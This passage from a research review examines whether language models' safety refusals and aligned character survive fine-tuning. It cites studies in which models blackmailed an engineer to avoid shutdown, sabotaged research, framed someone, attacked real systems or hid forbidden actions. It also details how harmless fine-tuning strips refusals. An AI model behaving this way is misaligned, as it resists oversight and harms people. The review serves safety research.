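| Qwen2.5-7B | Dolly | 73.6% | 79.6% | 67.8% |

In all four comparisons, the copies with 256 extra examples ended up more harmful than the copies with none, even though they started with better scores. With 10,000 examples, three of the four did better than the copies with none, but all of them still fulfilled most harmful requests.

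The small set may have made things worse because its refusals were too similar in style. Huang, Chen and Dong found that models lose their safety faster when their safety answers are less varied. But Guo and colleagues didn't vary the style separately from the amount, so this is only a guess.

The type of alignment training made little difference. When Guo and colleagues aligned Llama 3.1 with direct preference optimisation instead of example answers, harmful compliance again started at 0%. It rose to 67.0% after 100 Alpaca examples and was 67.9% after 5,000, so the first 100 examples did almost all the damage. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) also describes models whose harmful compliance was low at first but differed sharply after harmless maths training.

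A model can also change internally before its behaviour shows the full effect. In the runs by Cao and colleagues that ended with weakened refusals, harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points over 200 training steps, but by only 9 points in the first 25. By then, the model's internal separation between harmful and harmless requests, measured just before the answer begins, had already fallen to half its original value, close to its final level.

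### Why refusals might fail after so little training

Guo and colleagues propose that a model already recognises harmful requests, and that alignment mostly teaches it to connect this recognition to a refusal. They call this connection routing. Harmless fine-tuning breaks the connection, but the model can still recognise harm.

Recognition does seem to survive, since the probes described earlier found it in all 138 fine-tuned models. Where the connection breaks is less certain. Guo and colleagues place the break in the last layers, based partly on the Fisher information matrix, the measure of sensitivity to weight changes used in the geometric theory. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the highest sensitivity in part of the last layer rose to 11.2 times its earlier value for refusals, but only 1.2 times for a science test.

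The loss of refusals could have caused the higher sensitivity, rather than the other way around. The researchers measured sensitivity from the slope of log p, where p is the probability of a refusal. For a simple choice between refusing and complying, the slope with respect to the log-odds is 1 − p, and the matrix uses the square of this slope. The square is 0.0001 when the model refuses with probability 0.99, and 0.36 when it refuses with probability 0.4. The measured sensitivity therefore rises as refusals become less likely, whatever the cause.

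Guo and colleagues also copied the aligned model's internal state into the fine-tuned model, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer restored 97% of the original preference for words of refusal over words of compliance. But the last layer's state almost completely determines the next word, so copying it would transfer nearly any difference between two models. Cao and colleagues compared runs that lost refusals with runs that kept them, and found that the two groups began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, so the connection may break well before the end of the network.

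Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Harmful compliance fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model trained on 256 extra safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model trained on 10,000. The model with 10,000 examples almost always continued a refusal once it had begun, but it no longer started one reliably. More examples of the same kind may make a model better at continuing refusals without doing much to preserve their first few words through fine-tuning.

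### Safety data that resembles the later data

How well refusals survive fine-tuning can also depend on which safety examples a model was trained on. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built their own chat models from Llama 2 base models for *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained them on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with up to 7,700 safety examples, each pairing a harmful prompt with an answer from Llama-2-7b-Chat.

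The researchers measured similarity by recording the internal activity that each safety example produced in a model without safety training and comparing it with the activity from the later fine-tuning data. They then trained some models on the safety examples most similar to the later data and others on the least similar. They hypothesized that similar safety data would produce refusals that depend on a narrow range of situations, and that fine-tuning could easily disturb these refusals.

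Among models fine-tuned on harmless data, the largest difference was in the 13-billion-parameter model trained on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries. After this fine-tuning, 80.3% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe if its safety training had used 5,000 similar examples, compared with 70.0% if it had used 5,000 dissimilar ones. But models trained on similar examples were already less safe before fine-tuning, with an average of 16.7% unsafe answers compared with 10.3%, so more than half of the 10-point difference could have existed before fine-tuning.

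The comparison is cleaner for the 7-billion-parameter models because they started at nearly the same rate, 7.0% and 6.7%. After training on Alpaca, the rates were 44.7% with similar safety data and 39.7% with dissimilar data. After training on SAMSum, they were 39.0% and 35.7%. The gaps are small but in the expected direction. With 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse after Alpaca than either the similar or the dissimilar set, so chance may well account for several points.

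The effect reversed in one test with openly harmful data. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5,000 similar safety examples gave unsafe answers 67.0% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the one trained on dissimilar examples. Overall, similarity seems to matter, but usually less than the amount of safety data.

The study also makes a rare comparison of two model sizes trained on the same safety data. With all 7,700 safety examples, the 13-billion-parameter model gave unsafe answers more often than the 7-billion one before fine-tuning (9.0% against 3.3%), after fine-tuning on Alpaca (38.0% against 32.3%) and after fine-tuning on SAMSum (53.3% against 29.7%). The larger model therefore had no advantage here, unlike the largest Qwen3 model in the tests on Dolly.

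### Do better-aligned models lose more?

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned open models on insecure code and found that the higher a model's alignment score was at the start, the further it fell, with a correlation of −0.60 (p = 0.002). The correlation was the same after they controlled for model size. If more alignment made traits last, the models that started out better aligned should have lost less.

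The correlation of −0.60 is weaker evidence than its p-value suggests. The study had 23 runs from 12 open models, and runs of the same model share a starting score, so they are not independent. With 12 independent models, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.04.

#### Fragile alignment

Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that alignment may depend on a single internal direction, and may be more concentrated along it in well-aligned models. Disturbing that direction would then do more damage in those models. This would be real fragility, and a developer who improves a model's alignment score may also make the model easier to damage.

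#### More room to fall

The correlation could also come from the way the researchers measured the change. A model's loss is its starting score minus its final score, so the starting score appears on both sides of the comparison. If starting and final scores vary equally between models and have a correlation of ρ, the correlation between the starting score and the change is

−√((1 − ρ) / 2)

If the final score is uncorrelated with the starting score, ρ is 0 and the formula gives −0.71. It gives −0.60 when ρ is 0.28. In that case, models that started better aligned would also have finished somewhat better aligned, even though they lost more.

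This conclusion depends on starting and final scores having equal spread. If final scores varied twice as much as starting scores, the same correlation of −0.60 would imply a ρ of about −0.23, and the better-aligned models would tend to finish worse. Only this second case would be a reason to avoid a well-aligned model. Controlling for size doesn't distinguish the two cases, because the starting score is still part of the measured change.

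#### Sensitivity to any fine-tuning

Better-aligned models might lose more alignment from any fine-tuning, even on harmless data. Schreiber and Goldstein favour this explanation because a model's starting score did not predict how much its insecure-code copy differed from its secure-code copy (r = −0.15, p = 0.50). They suggest that insecure code may add roughly the same amount of harm to every model, on top of the loss that any fine-tuning would cause.

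That result is evidence against a special weakness to insecure code, but with 23 runs, the true correlation could still be as strong as −0.5. The result also doesn't distinguish general sensitivity to fine-tuning from the effect of a higher starting score, which leaves more room to fall. Both copies have the same starting score, so subtracting one copy's change from the other's cancels it out.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested GPT-4o separately, and its results don't fit the idea of general sensitivity very well. Its alignment score started high, at 91.8%, and fell by only 1.4 points after training on secure code, compared with 14.8 points after training on insecure code.

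A model's starting score also doesn't reliably predict how many refusals it will lose. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with 0.7% harmful compliance, but the rate rose to between 34% and 59% in the LoRA runs that weakened its refusals. Gemma-3-12B started at 7.3% and never exceeded 24%. Ministral-8B had both the highest starting rate, 24.3%, and the highest final rate, 91.7%.

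Three Qwen3 models in that study had starting scores within 2 points of each other, so they can be compared by size. Their highest rates after LoRA training were 34% with 8 billion parameters, 36% with 14 billion and 22% with 32 billion. This gives some support to the earlier finding that the largest of the three keeps refusals best.

### Emergent misalignment in models without safety training

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested the value of safety training by leaving it out of a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o. Its post-training data contained no refusals or safety-related requests, and further training rewarded it for answering everything. The researchers fine-tuned this model and the ordinary GPT-4o on wrong answers in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, then used 44 prompts to test both for malicious,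 illegal or unethical answers.

The helpful-only model started with a misalignment score of 7%, mostly because of a few kinds of responses, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user. After fine-tuning, it and the safety-trained version were broadly misaligned to a similar degree. Safety training therefore gave GPT-4o no clear protection against emergent misalignment, but didn't make it worse.

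Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers rewarded both o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a helpful-only version of it for wrong answers or insecure code. The helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) also describes the effect as strongest in that version.

Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers. In ordinary fine-tuning, somebody else writes the bad answers, so the safety-trained and helpful-only models learn from the same text. In reinforcement learning, the grader can reward only what the model produces. Suppose the safety-trained model writes a malicious answer once in 1,000 attempts and the helpful-only model does so 50 times. The helpful-only model then gives the grader 50 times as many malicious answers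 to reward.

The two versions may have had different amounts of training, though, because the researchers tested the latest copy from each run that was still mostly coherent, and this could come at different points. The helpful-only o3-mini also still refused requests in some areas, so it represents less safety training rather than none.

The starting model also seemed to matter in tests where people had written the fine-tuning data. Broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. Earlier safety training may therefore offer some protection when the fine-tuning data are less extreme than deliberately wrong answers.

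#### Starting from a base model

Base models have no post-training to lose, but they can still become misaligned, as the runs on insecure code showed. Zhang and colleagues also cite Betley and colleagues (2026), who found emergent misalignment in pretrained models.

Emergent misalignment might still involve a partial return to pretraining. Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned Qwen models with their pretrained versions on 320 questions from a test of harmful behaviour. In six of seven cases, questions that drew more harmful answers from the pretrained model tended to draw more harmful answers from the misaligned model too. But the average correlation was only 0.30, which accounts for 9% of the variation, and the typical scores of the two models differed in all seven cases. Some questions may also draw worse answers from almost any model, which would produce a correlation without any return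 to pretraining.

Neither base nor post-trained models consistently shift less under fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on insecure code, as described earlier, the post-trained version of DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted more than its base model, while the post-trained version of Qwen3-30B shifted less. The post-trained Llama model with 70 billion parameters also shifted less than the base model, but the two come from different releases, so post-training may not be the reason.

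### How much remains and how much is lost

Many of these results conflict less than they seem to, because some studies measure how safe a model is after fine-tuning and others measure how much its safety dropped. Data from Hsiung and colleagues show both patterns in the same models. The table gives the share of harmful requests that their 7-billion-parameter models answered safely before and after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The sets of 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples are random selections.

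| Safety examples | Before | After | Points lost | Fraction retained | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 78.3% | 43.7% | 34.7 | 56% | 1.54 |
| 5,000 | 93.3% | 58.7% | 34.7 | 63% | 2.29 |
| 7,700 | 96.7% | 67.7% | 29.0 | 70% | 2.63 |

The model trained on the most safety data was the safest after fine-tuning and kept the largest fraction of its safe answers, but its odds of giving a safe answer fell the most. A reader could conclude from the log-odds alone that better-aligned models are more fragile, but would conclude from the final rates alone that more safety data is better.

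The version with no safety data instead rose from 36.7% safe answers to 44.7%. Fine-tuning on Alpaca therefore narrowed the full safety set's advantage over no safety data from 60 points to 23. The remaining gap is a more direct measure of how much the safety training lasted, because both models had the same fine-tuning.

By that measure, how much of the advantage survives depends heavily on the new data. About 38% of it survived fine-tuning on Alpaca and 43% survived SAMSum, but only 19% survived 100 openly harmful examples. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the figures were 19%, 51% and 15%. Prior safety training seems to help least when later examples directly teach the opposite behaviour. *TamperBench* is consistent with this, since its base and post-trained models with 8 billion parameters refused about equally often after malicious tampering.

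The distinction between how safe a model ends up and how much safety it loses also helps in interpreting the other studies. The copies in the main *LoX* experiment all started at about 0% harmful compliance, so the one with the lowest final rate also lost the least. Guo and colleagues' models with 10,000 extra examples finished safer than those with none in three of the four comparisons, but lost more points in two of those three. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation concerns only the loss. In OpenAI's ordinary fine-tuning experiment, the safety-trained version of GPT-4o started safer than the other version but ended at a similar level, so it lost more.

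Ji and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile, because their models with more alignment data deteriorated faster and finished with worse scores. In Hsiung and colleagues' test with 100 harmful examples, the models with more safety data finished slightly safer, giving 36.0% safe answers with the full safety set and 23.7% with 1,000 safety examples. Both studies used BeaverTails prompts and Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters, but Ji and colleagues used up to 2,000 unsafe examples and a different safety score. Either difference might explain the disagreement, but neither study tested this.

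## Character training and alignment during pretraining

More safety data usually helps refusals last longer, but not always, so the kind of alignment training and its timing may matter too. Some researchers start during pretraining by adding text about well-behaved AI. Others try to teach a whole character, or the reasons for good behaviour along with the behaviour. Both approaches have produced gains that lasted through the developer's own next stage of training. There is much less evidence about whether the gains last through later fine-tuning on somebody else's data, and hardly any about the effect of model size.

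### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Pretraining data contains a lot of writing about AI, from science fiction to research on AI risk, and much of it describes AI behaving badly. A model might learn from this text how an AI assistant is expected to act. To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text. Next came midtraining, a shorter stage on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality data.

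Their test has 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation, such as designing a successor model, and offers an aligned action and a misaligned one that would help the AI keep its power or goals. For 2,671 questions, the researchers had other language models write thousands of documents about an AI in a similar situation. In these documents, which include news articles, textbook chapters and film plots, the AI takes the aligned action for stated reasons. The documents made up about 1% of the training text.

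On questions with matching documents in the added training data, the ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On the other 1,503 questions, which had no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, with rates of 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second.

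All the models then went through the same post-training, which included safety examples. They were tested on the questions with matching documents. When the models were prompted as a "helpful, honest, and harmless AI assistant", the one trained on the added text chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Without that prompt, the rates were 13% and 35%.

The ordinary model may be a weak comparison. OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, two released models of about the same size, chose the misaligned action 8% and 13% of the time when given the same prompt. Their training differed in many ways but did not include these documents. More thorough ordinary training might therefore achieve a similar score.

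### Did the gain survive further training?

Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned the post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models mostly kept their misalignment rates, so the benefit of the added documents remained. The researchers found no sign of the return to pretrained behaviour that Ji and colleagues' theory predicts.

This was a mild test, though, because the models had already trained on the multiple-choice questions, so part of the new data required little change. The ordinary model's misalignment rate also stayed about the same, so the experiment can't show that alignment from pretraining lasts longer than alignment from post-training. Nor did it measure refusals, which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples can badly weaken in other models.

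The added documents did not protect against emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four versions of their model on Turner and colleagues' three kinds of bad advice. All four became broadly misaligned, and none did consistently better than the others. After fine-tuning on risky financial advice, the version trained on the aligned documents recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

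#### A test on a stronger model

Tice and colleagues used only one model size. A follow-up from March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, used some of the same documents with a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. One copy was trained on 340 million tokens about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics, code and other questions, partly through reinforcement learning. None had safety training, so that any differences would come from the documents.

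On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on aligned and misaligned documents mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the third copy. In tests where the copies acted as agents, using tools to carry out tasks, the three average scores did not differ significantly.

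The amount of text may have been too small, or the later reinforcement learning may have outweighed it. OpenAI also suggests that training on documents about alignment might make the subject more salient to a model, whatever the AI in the documents does. One of Tice and colleagues' results fits this. The model pretrained with documents about misaligned AI chose misaligned actions 21% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. But when they added such documents only at the end of pretraining, the rate was 43%, so the content of the documents can matter.

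The two studies show that a large gain on questions close to the training documents may not extend to the work people give a model. The studies differ in far more than model size, so they can't show that the effect shrinks in larger models.

### Early or late?

Tice and colleagues also tried adding the aligned documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra 1 billion tokens of training at the end. This table shows how often the models, when told in the prompt that they were an AI, chose the misaligned action before and after post-training. The last column is the fall in the log-odds of choosing the aligned action.

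| When the documents appeared | Tokens of documents | Before post-training | After post-training | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% | 0.33 |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% | 1.38 |
| Extra training at the end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% | 2.92 |

The late documents had the strongest immediate effect, but more of it was lost during post-training. The model trained on aligned documents throughout changed least, but it was also trained on about eleven times as many of them, so the amount could explain this instead of the timing. The last row may be the most useful to a developer, because a short extra stage achieved nearly the same final result without pretraining a new model.

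*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared start times for safety data in models of 1.7 billion parameters. The data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant refuses. Some versions also had a special tag scattered through harmful text. The models started on this data at the beginning of pretraining, after 20% of it, after 60% or never. Before then, they saw only safe text. All the models went through the same post-training, which included safety examples, and then trained for one pass on the maths problems in GSM8K.

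With ordinary sampling of answers, the model that started on the safety data after 20% of pretraining was the safest after the maths training, even though it had seen less safety data than the model that started on it from the beginning. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may absorb safety training more deeply once it has learned the basics of language. However, the ranges they report seem to come from sampling answers repeatedly, not from repeating the pretraining, so small differences between start times could be due to chance.

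The best start time also depended on how the model produced its answers. Sam and colleagues tried a method that develops ten continuations at once and regularly drops the half most likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. With this method, the model that had seen the tag from the beginning was the safest after the maths training, probably because it had learned to link the tag with harmful text more reliably.

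#### A habit of checking for harm

A model can work out harmful answers from harmless facts, so removing harmful text from pretraining doesn't always prevent it from giving such answers. Li, Tang and colleagues showed this in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), using an invented medical world. They trained a small model on text about which drugs cause which effects, including dangerous ones, but left out all answers to questions about how to cause a dangerous effect. After harmless fine-tuning, the model answered 43% of such questions. A model trained without any mention of dangerous effects answered almost none, but its accuracy on ordinary questions was 54%, compared with 73% for a model trained on everything.

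Li and colleagues instead trained models to check their own text. They divided pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and inserted a small safety classifier's label after each one. They ended the document after any "unsafe" label, so that the model would learn to stop there. They did the same with the example answers in post-training. In the medical setting, this reduced harmful answers after fine-tuning to 2%, and the models answered 75% of ordinary questions correctly.

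They then pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on real web text, with verdicts included, and compared it with one that had learned the verdicts only in post-training. Both models stayed safe after fine-tuning on harmless maths problems. When fine-tuned on openly harmful examples, the post-training-only model soon lost the habit, while the model that had seen verdicts in pretraining mostly kept it. This is fairly direct evidence that starting earlier can make a trait more durable, although the model that started earlier had also seen far more verdicts.

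The protection depended on two measures that Li and colleagues assumed the company providing the model would take: mixing about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and prompting the model to begin each answer with a verdict. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can leave both out. Without them, harmful compliance rose from 0% to 21% after the maths training and from 7% to 80% after the harmful examples.

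*Beyond Safe Data* also compared models with 135 million, 360 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Including verdicts in pretraining made models of every size more resistant to manipulative prompts. But among models that learned the verdicts only in post-training, larger ones were much better at recognising unsafe text, so starting early might matter less in large models. The researchers compared the sizes on prompts and classification, but did not compare how they responded to fine-tuning.

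### Teaching the reasons for good behaviour

In 2025, Anthropic found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for training that would prevent this kind of behaviour in general. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios that offered it a chance to commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. These are the average rates at which it did so after different kinds of training:

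| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same data with reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first result is surprising because every training example showed the model behaving well in a scenario much like the test. Kutasov and colleagues then added instructions encouraging ethical reasoning to the prompt, collected the new answers and removed the instructions before training. In each new example, the model still did the right thing but also explained why.

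The last kind of data is very different from the test. The user has the dilemma, and the model gives advice in a conversation without tools. Claude drafted each answer and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave. Without the revision, the rate was 19%. The quality of the answers therefore mattered much more than the number of examples.

The advice data also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test did not improve the audit results. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such scenarios. That model almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

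#### Documents about Claude's character

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI behaving admirably. A large set of both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Tice and colleagues had less success with fiction. Their hundreds of millions of tokens of stories, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, helped much less than documents matched to the test. They suggest that their 6.9-billion-parameter models may have been too small to generalise from ordinary stories to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic's stories also differed in describing the AI's reasoning and feelings in detail.

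Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a training stage between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning, in which models were trained on documents discussing their intended behaviour. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on.

#### Did the effects last?

To test whether the improvement lasted, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three trained on the constitution documents and one not. They then trained all four with reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behaviour. The three kept their advantage over the fourth, and their alignment continued to improve.

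This shows that what the documents taught can survive a developer's next stage of training. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded much the same behaviour, so the result is only weak evidence about fine-tuning on unrelated or harmful data. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two sizes of Claude and have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less hopeful about Anthropic's experience, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned recent incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

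The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that the most obvious training barely worked outside its own scenarios, and that better data worked on their tests, but those tests can't cover everything a model does in use. Lindsey's remark is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but it gives reason to doubt that a model with good audit scores has a stable character in every situation. Both accounts are about new situations, though, and a trait that appears in all of them could still disappear after fine-tuning.

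### Training a character step by step

AI companies publish few details of how they train a model's character. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) released a complete method and used it to give three chat models 11 characters, such as sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious. The models were Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

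The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements for each character. Those for the humorous character included "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". They gave these statements to a larger model, asked it to play the character, and collected its answers to many prompts. The model being trained answered the same prompts without seeing the statements. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation to train it to prefer the larger model's answers to its own.

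Next, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character, such as an encyclopedia entry about its beliefs and values, and held 2,000 conversations with another copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then fine-tuned it on all of this text to fill in details that the original statements had left out.

To measure the result, they repeatedly told a model to adopt one of two traits without revealing which, and had another model guess its choice. From 25,000 such choices, they ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model preferred them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the same character, so different starting models ended up with similar preferences.

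The robustness tests added instructions designed to make the model drop its character. The trained characters withstood these instructions better than those created with a system prompt or by adjusting the model's internal activity as it answered. Maiya and colleagues take this as a sign that the character had become the model's default and was more than a role.

#### The same characters in agent tasks

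A 2026 follow-up tested ten of these characters on tasks in which each model used simulated tools and finished by sending an email. A classifier then predicted the character from the text of the email, as it had from ordinary chat answers. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, was between 0.86 and 0.94 on chat answers but only 0.29 to 0.55 on the emails. Random guessing would score about 0.09.

Some of this drop may come from the classifier, which was trained on chat answers and might misread emails even when the character is present. But when a model drafted the email in a conversation, without the tools, its character was much easier to recognise, so the agent setting seems to have weakened the character itself. Training on the model's own reflections helped. Models that had completed only the first stage, without this training, scored lower on the emails, between 0.18 and 0.26.

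The three models come from different companies and are all fairly small, so neither the original study nor the follow-up can show whether larger models keep a character better across formats.

### Resisting a prompt and surviving new training

Neither robustness test involved further training. A hostile prompt or an agent task changes the model's input but not its weights, so a character that fades while the model uses tools can return in the next conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so any loss of character it causes can affect every later conversation and last until somebody trains the model again.

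How a model behaves before fine-tuning doesn't predict how well that behavior will last afterward. In *Beyond Safe Data*, three models refused nearly all direct harmful requests before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, two of them fulfilled more than 75%, while the model trained to check its own text fulfilled few. To find out whether the characters in *Open Character Training* are durable, researchers would have to fine-tune those models on unrelated data and repeat the measurements.

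#### When a company wants to change a decision

Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, asked how easily a company can change the way a model moderates content. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct decide whether to remove or allow 500 medical claims and 500 social media posts, without giving them a policy. They then applied a more permissive or a more restrictive policy, either in the prompt or by fine-tuning on examples that followed it. The table shows the share of the relevant original decisions that changed:

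| Model | Content and new policy | Policy in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Medical, permissive | 69.4% | 33.1%* |
| Llama | Medical, restrictive | 10.2% | 45.2% |
| Llama | Hate speech, permissive | 50.9% | 60.6% |
| Llama | Hate speech, restrictive | 48.0% | 21.3% |
| Mistral | Medical, permissive | 80.0% | 59.0%* |
| Mistral | Medical, restrictive | 67.4% | 49.5%* |
| Mistral | Hate speech, permissive | 73.4% | 64.0% |
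| Mistral | Hate speech, restrictive | 58.1% | 11.6% |

(*The training set had only about 520 examples instead of 1,500.)

Many decisions did not change when the prompt contained a new policy. Llama, for example, still allowed 90% of the medical claims it had allowed before, even with a policy against unproven ones. Fine-tuning changed fewer decisions than prompting in six of the eight cases. Barreto and colleagues conclude that deeper adaptation does not simply weaken a model's earlier habits. The evidence for that conclusion is limited because the three training sets were small, and the one for the permissive medical policy consisted mostly of examples of removal, which would teach the model to remove claims rather than allow them.

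A larger problem is that some unchanged decisions were probably correct. For a restrictive policy, Barreto and colleagues counted everything the model had originally allowed, including content the new policy gave no reason to remove. Llama had allowed 127 of the social media posts, and the paper's percentages imply that 99 of these were neither hateful nor offensive. The fine-tuned model still allowed 94 of the 99 and removed 22 of the other 28. With only the prompt, Llama removed 61 of the 127, including at least 33 inoffensive posts. The fine-tuned model therefore seems to have followed the policy more accurately, although it scored worse.

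Every row of the table uses the same counting method, so the figures overstate how much the models resisted. A better measure would count only the decisions that the new policy requires the model to change. The two models are also close in size, so the comparison can't show whether larger models hold on to their decisions more firmly.

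## What can distort a comparison between models

A comparison between a small released model and a large one rarely isolates size. The developer may have trained them differently, the same fine-tuning settings can affect them unequally, and a test can measure one less accurately than the other. Any of these differences can make traits appear to vary with size or hide a real effect of size.

### Different recipes within one family

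Models in the same family don't always have the same training recipe. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, covers eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The team pretrained each on about 36 trillion tokens, so the smallest was trained on over 50 times as many tokens per parameter as the 32-billion-parameter model. Longer pretraining can make a model of a given size more fragile, so the small Qwen3 models might lose more under fine-tuning for that reason. By contrast, Google DeepMind's Gemma Team trained its larger models on more text, according to its *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025).

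| Model | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 36 trillion | 60,000 | Distillation |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 trillion | 4,500 | Distillation |
| Qwen3-14B | 36 trillion | 2,600 | Distillation |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 trillion | 1,100 | Four stages |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2 trillion | 2,000 | Distillation and reinforcement learning |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 trillion | 1,000 | Distillation and reinforcement learning |
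| Gemma-3-12B | 12 trillion | 1,000 | Distillation and reinforcement learning |
| Gemma-3-27B | 14 trillion | 500 | Distillation and reinforcement learning |

Only Qwen3's two flagship models, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through all four stages of post-training: training on worked examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning on maths and code, training that added answers without visible reasoning, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The team distilled the other six models from the flagships. Each was first trained on a flagship's answers, then generated its own and was trained to give each token about the same probability as the flagship did. Distillation took a tenth of the computing time of the four-stage process.

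Two results that seemed to favour larger models could reflect a difference in post-training instead. In Wang and colleagues' tests with Dolly and in Cao and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B ended with lower harmful compliance than Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The two smaller models, which were both distilled, had similar results in each study, and Qwen3-32B was the only one of the three with the full post-training. It is also much deeper, with 64 layers compared with 36 and 40. Size could still be the cause, but these data can't separate its effect from that of post-training. Adding the distilled models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters would help, because it would give five sizes with the same kind of post-training.

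The Gemma 3 models have more consistent training recipes, but they still differ in more than size. The smallest handles only text, while the others also process images and much longer inputs. The size difference also depends on whether embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token, are counted. They make up about 30% of the smallest model's parameters and 5% of the largest's, so the largest model is 27 times the size of the smallest with embeddings and 37 times without them.

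Neither report gives the amount of safety training at each model size. Google filtered unsafe material out of the pretraining data and taught its safety policies with example answers and reinforcement learning. The Qwen3 report doesn't describe a safety dataset. Anyone comparing sizes within these families therefore can't control for how thoroughly each model was already aligned, and a comparison between developers changes all of these things at once.

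### Different starting behaviour

Models of different sizes can also differ in how safely they behave before fine-tuning. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) generated new harmful prompts from records of real AI incidents. Gemma 3 gave unsafe answers to 6.2% of them at 1 billion parameters and to 14.5% at 27 billion. Using a separate set of prompts, they traced the larger model's unsafe behavior to answers that opened with an ethical warning and then gave the harmful content in full.

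If fine-tuning lowered the log-odds of a safe answer by 1 in both models, the smaller one would then answer safely 84.8% of the time and the larger one 68.4%. If a study reported only these final rates, readers could not tell that half of the 16-point gap existed before fine-tuning.

Researchers could give the larger model extra safety data until both models start at the same rate. But the two would then differ in how thoroughly they were aligned before fine-tuning, which would also confound the comparison.

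### Why equal data doesn't mean equal treatment

Two models fine-tuned on the same examples can change by different amounts if their batch sizes differ. The batch size is the number of examples used in each update, so smaller batches mean more updates per pass through the data. One pass through 5,400 examples takes 43 updates with batches of 128, which Schreiber and Goldstein used, and 169 with batches of 32, which Canale used.

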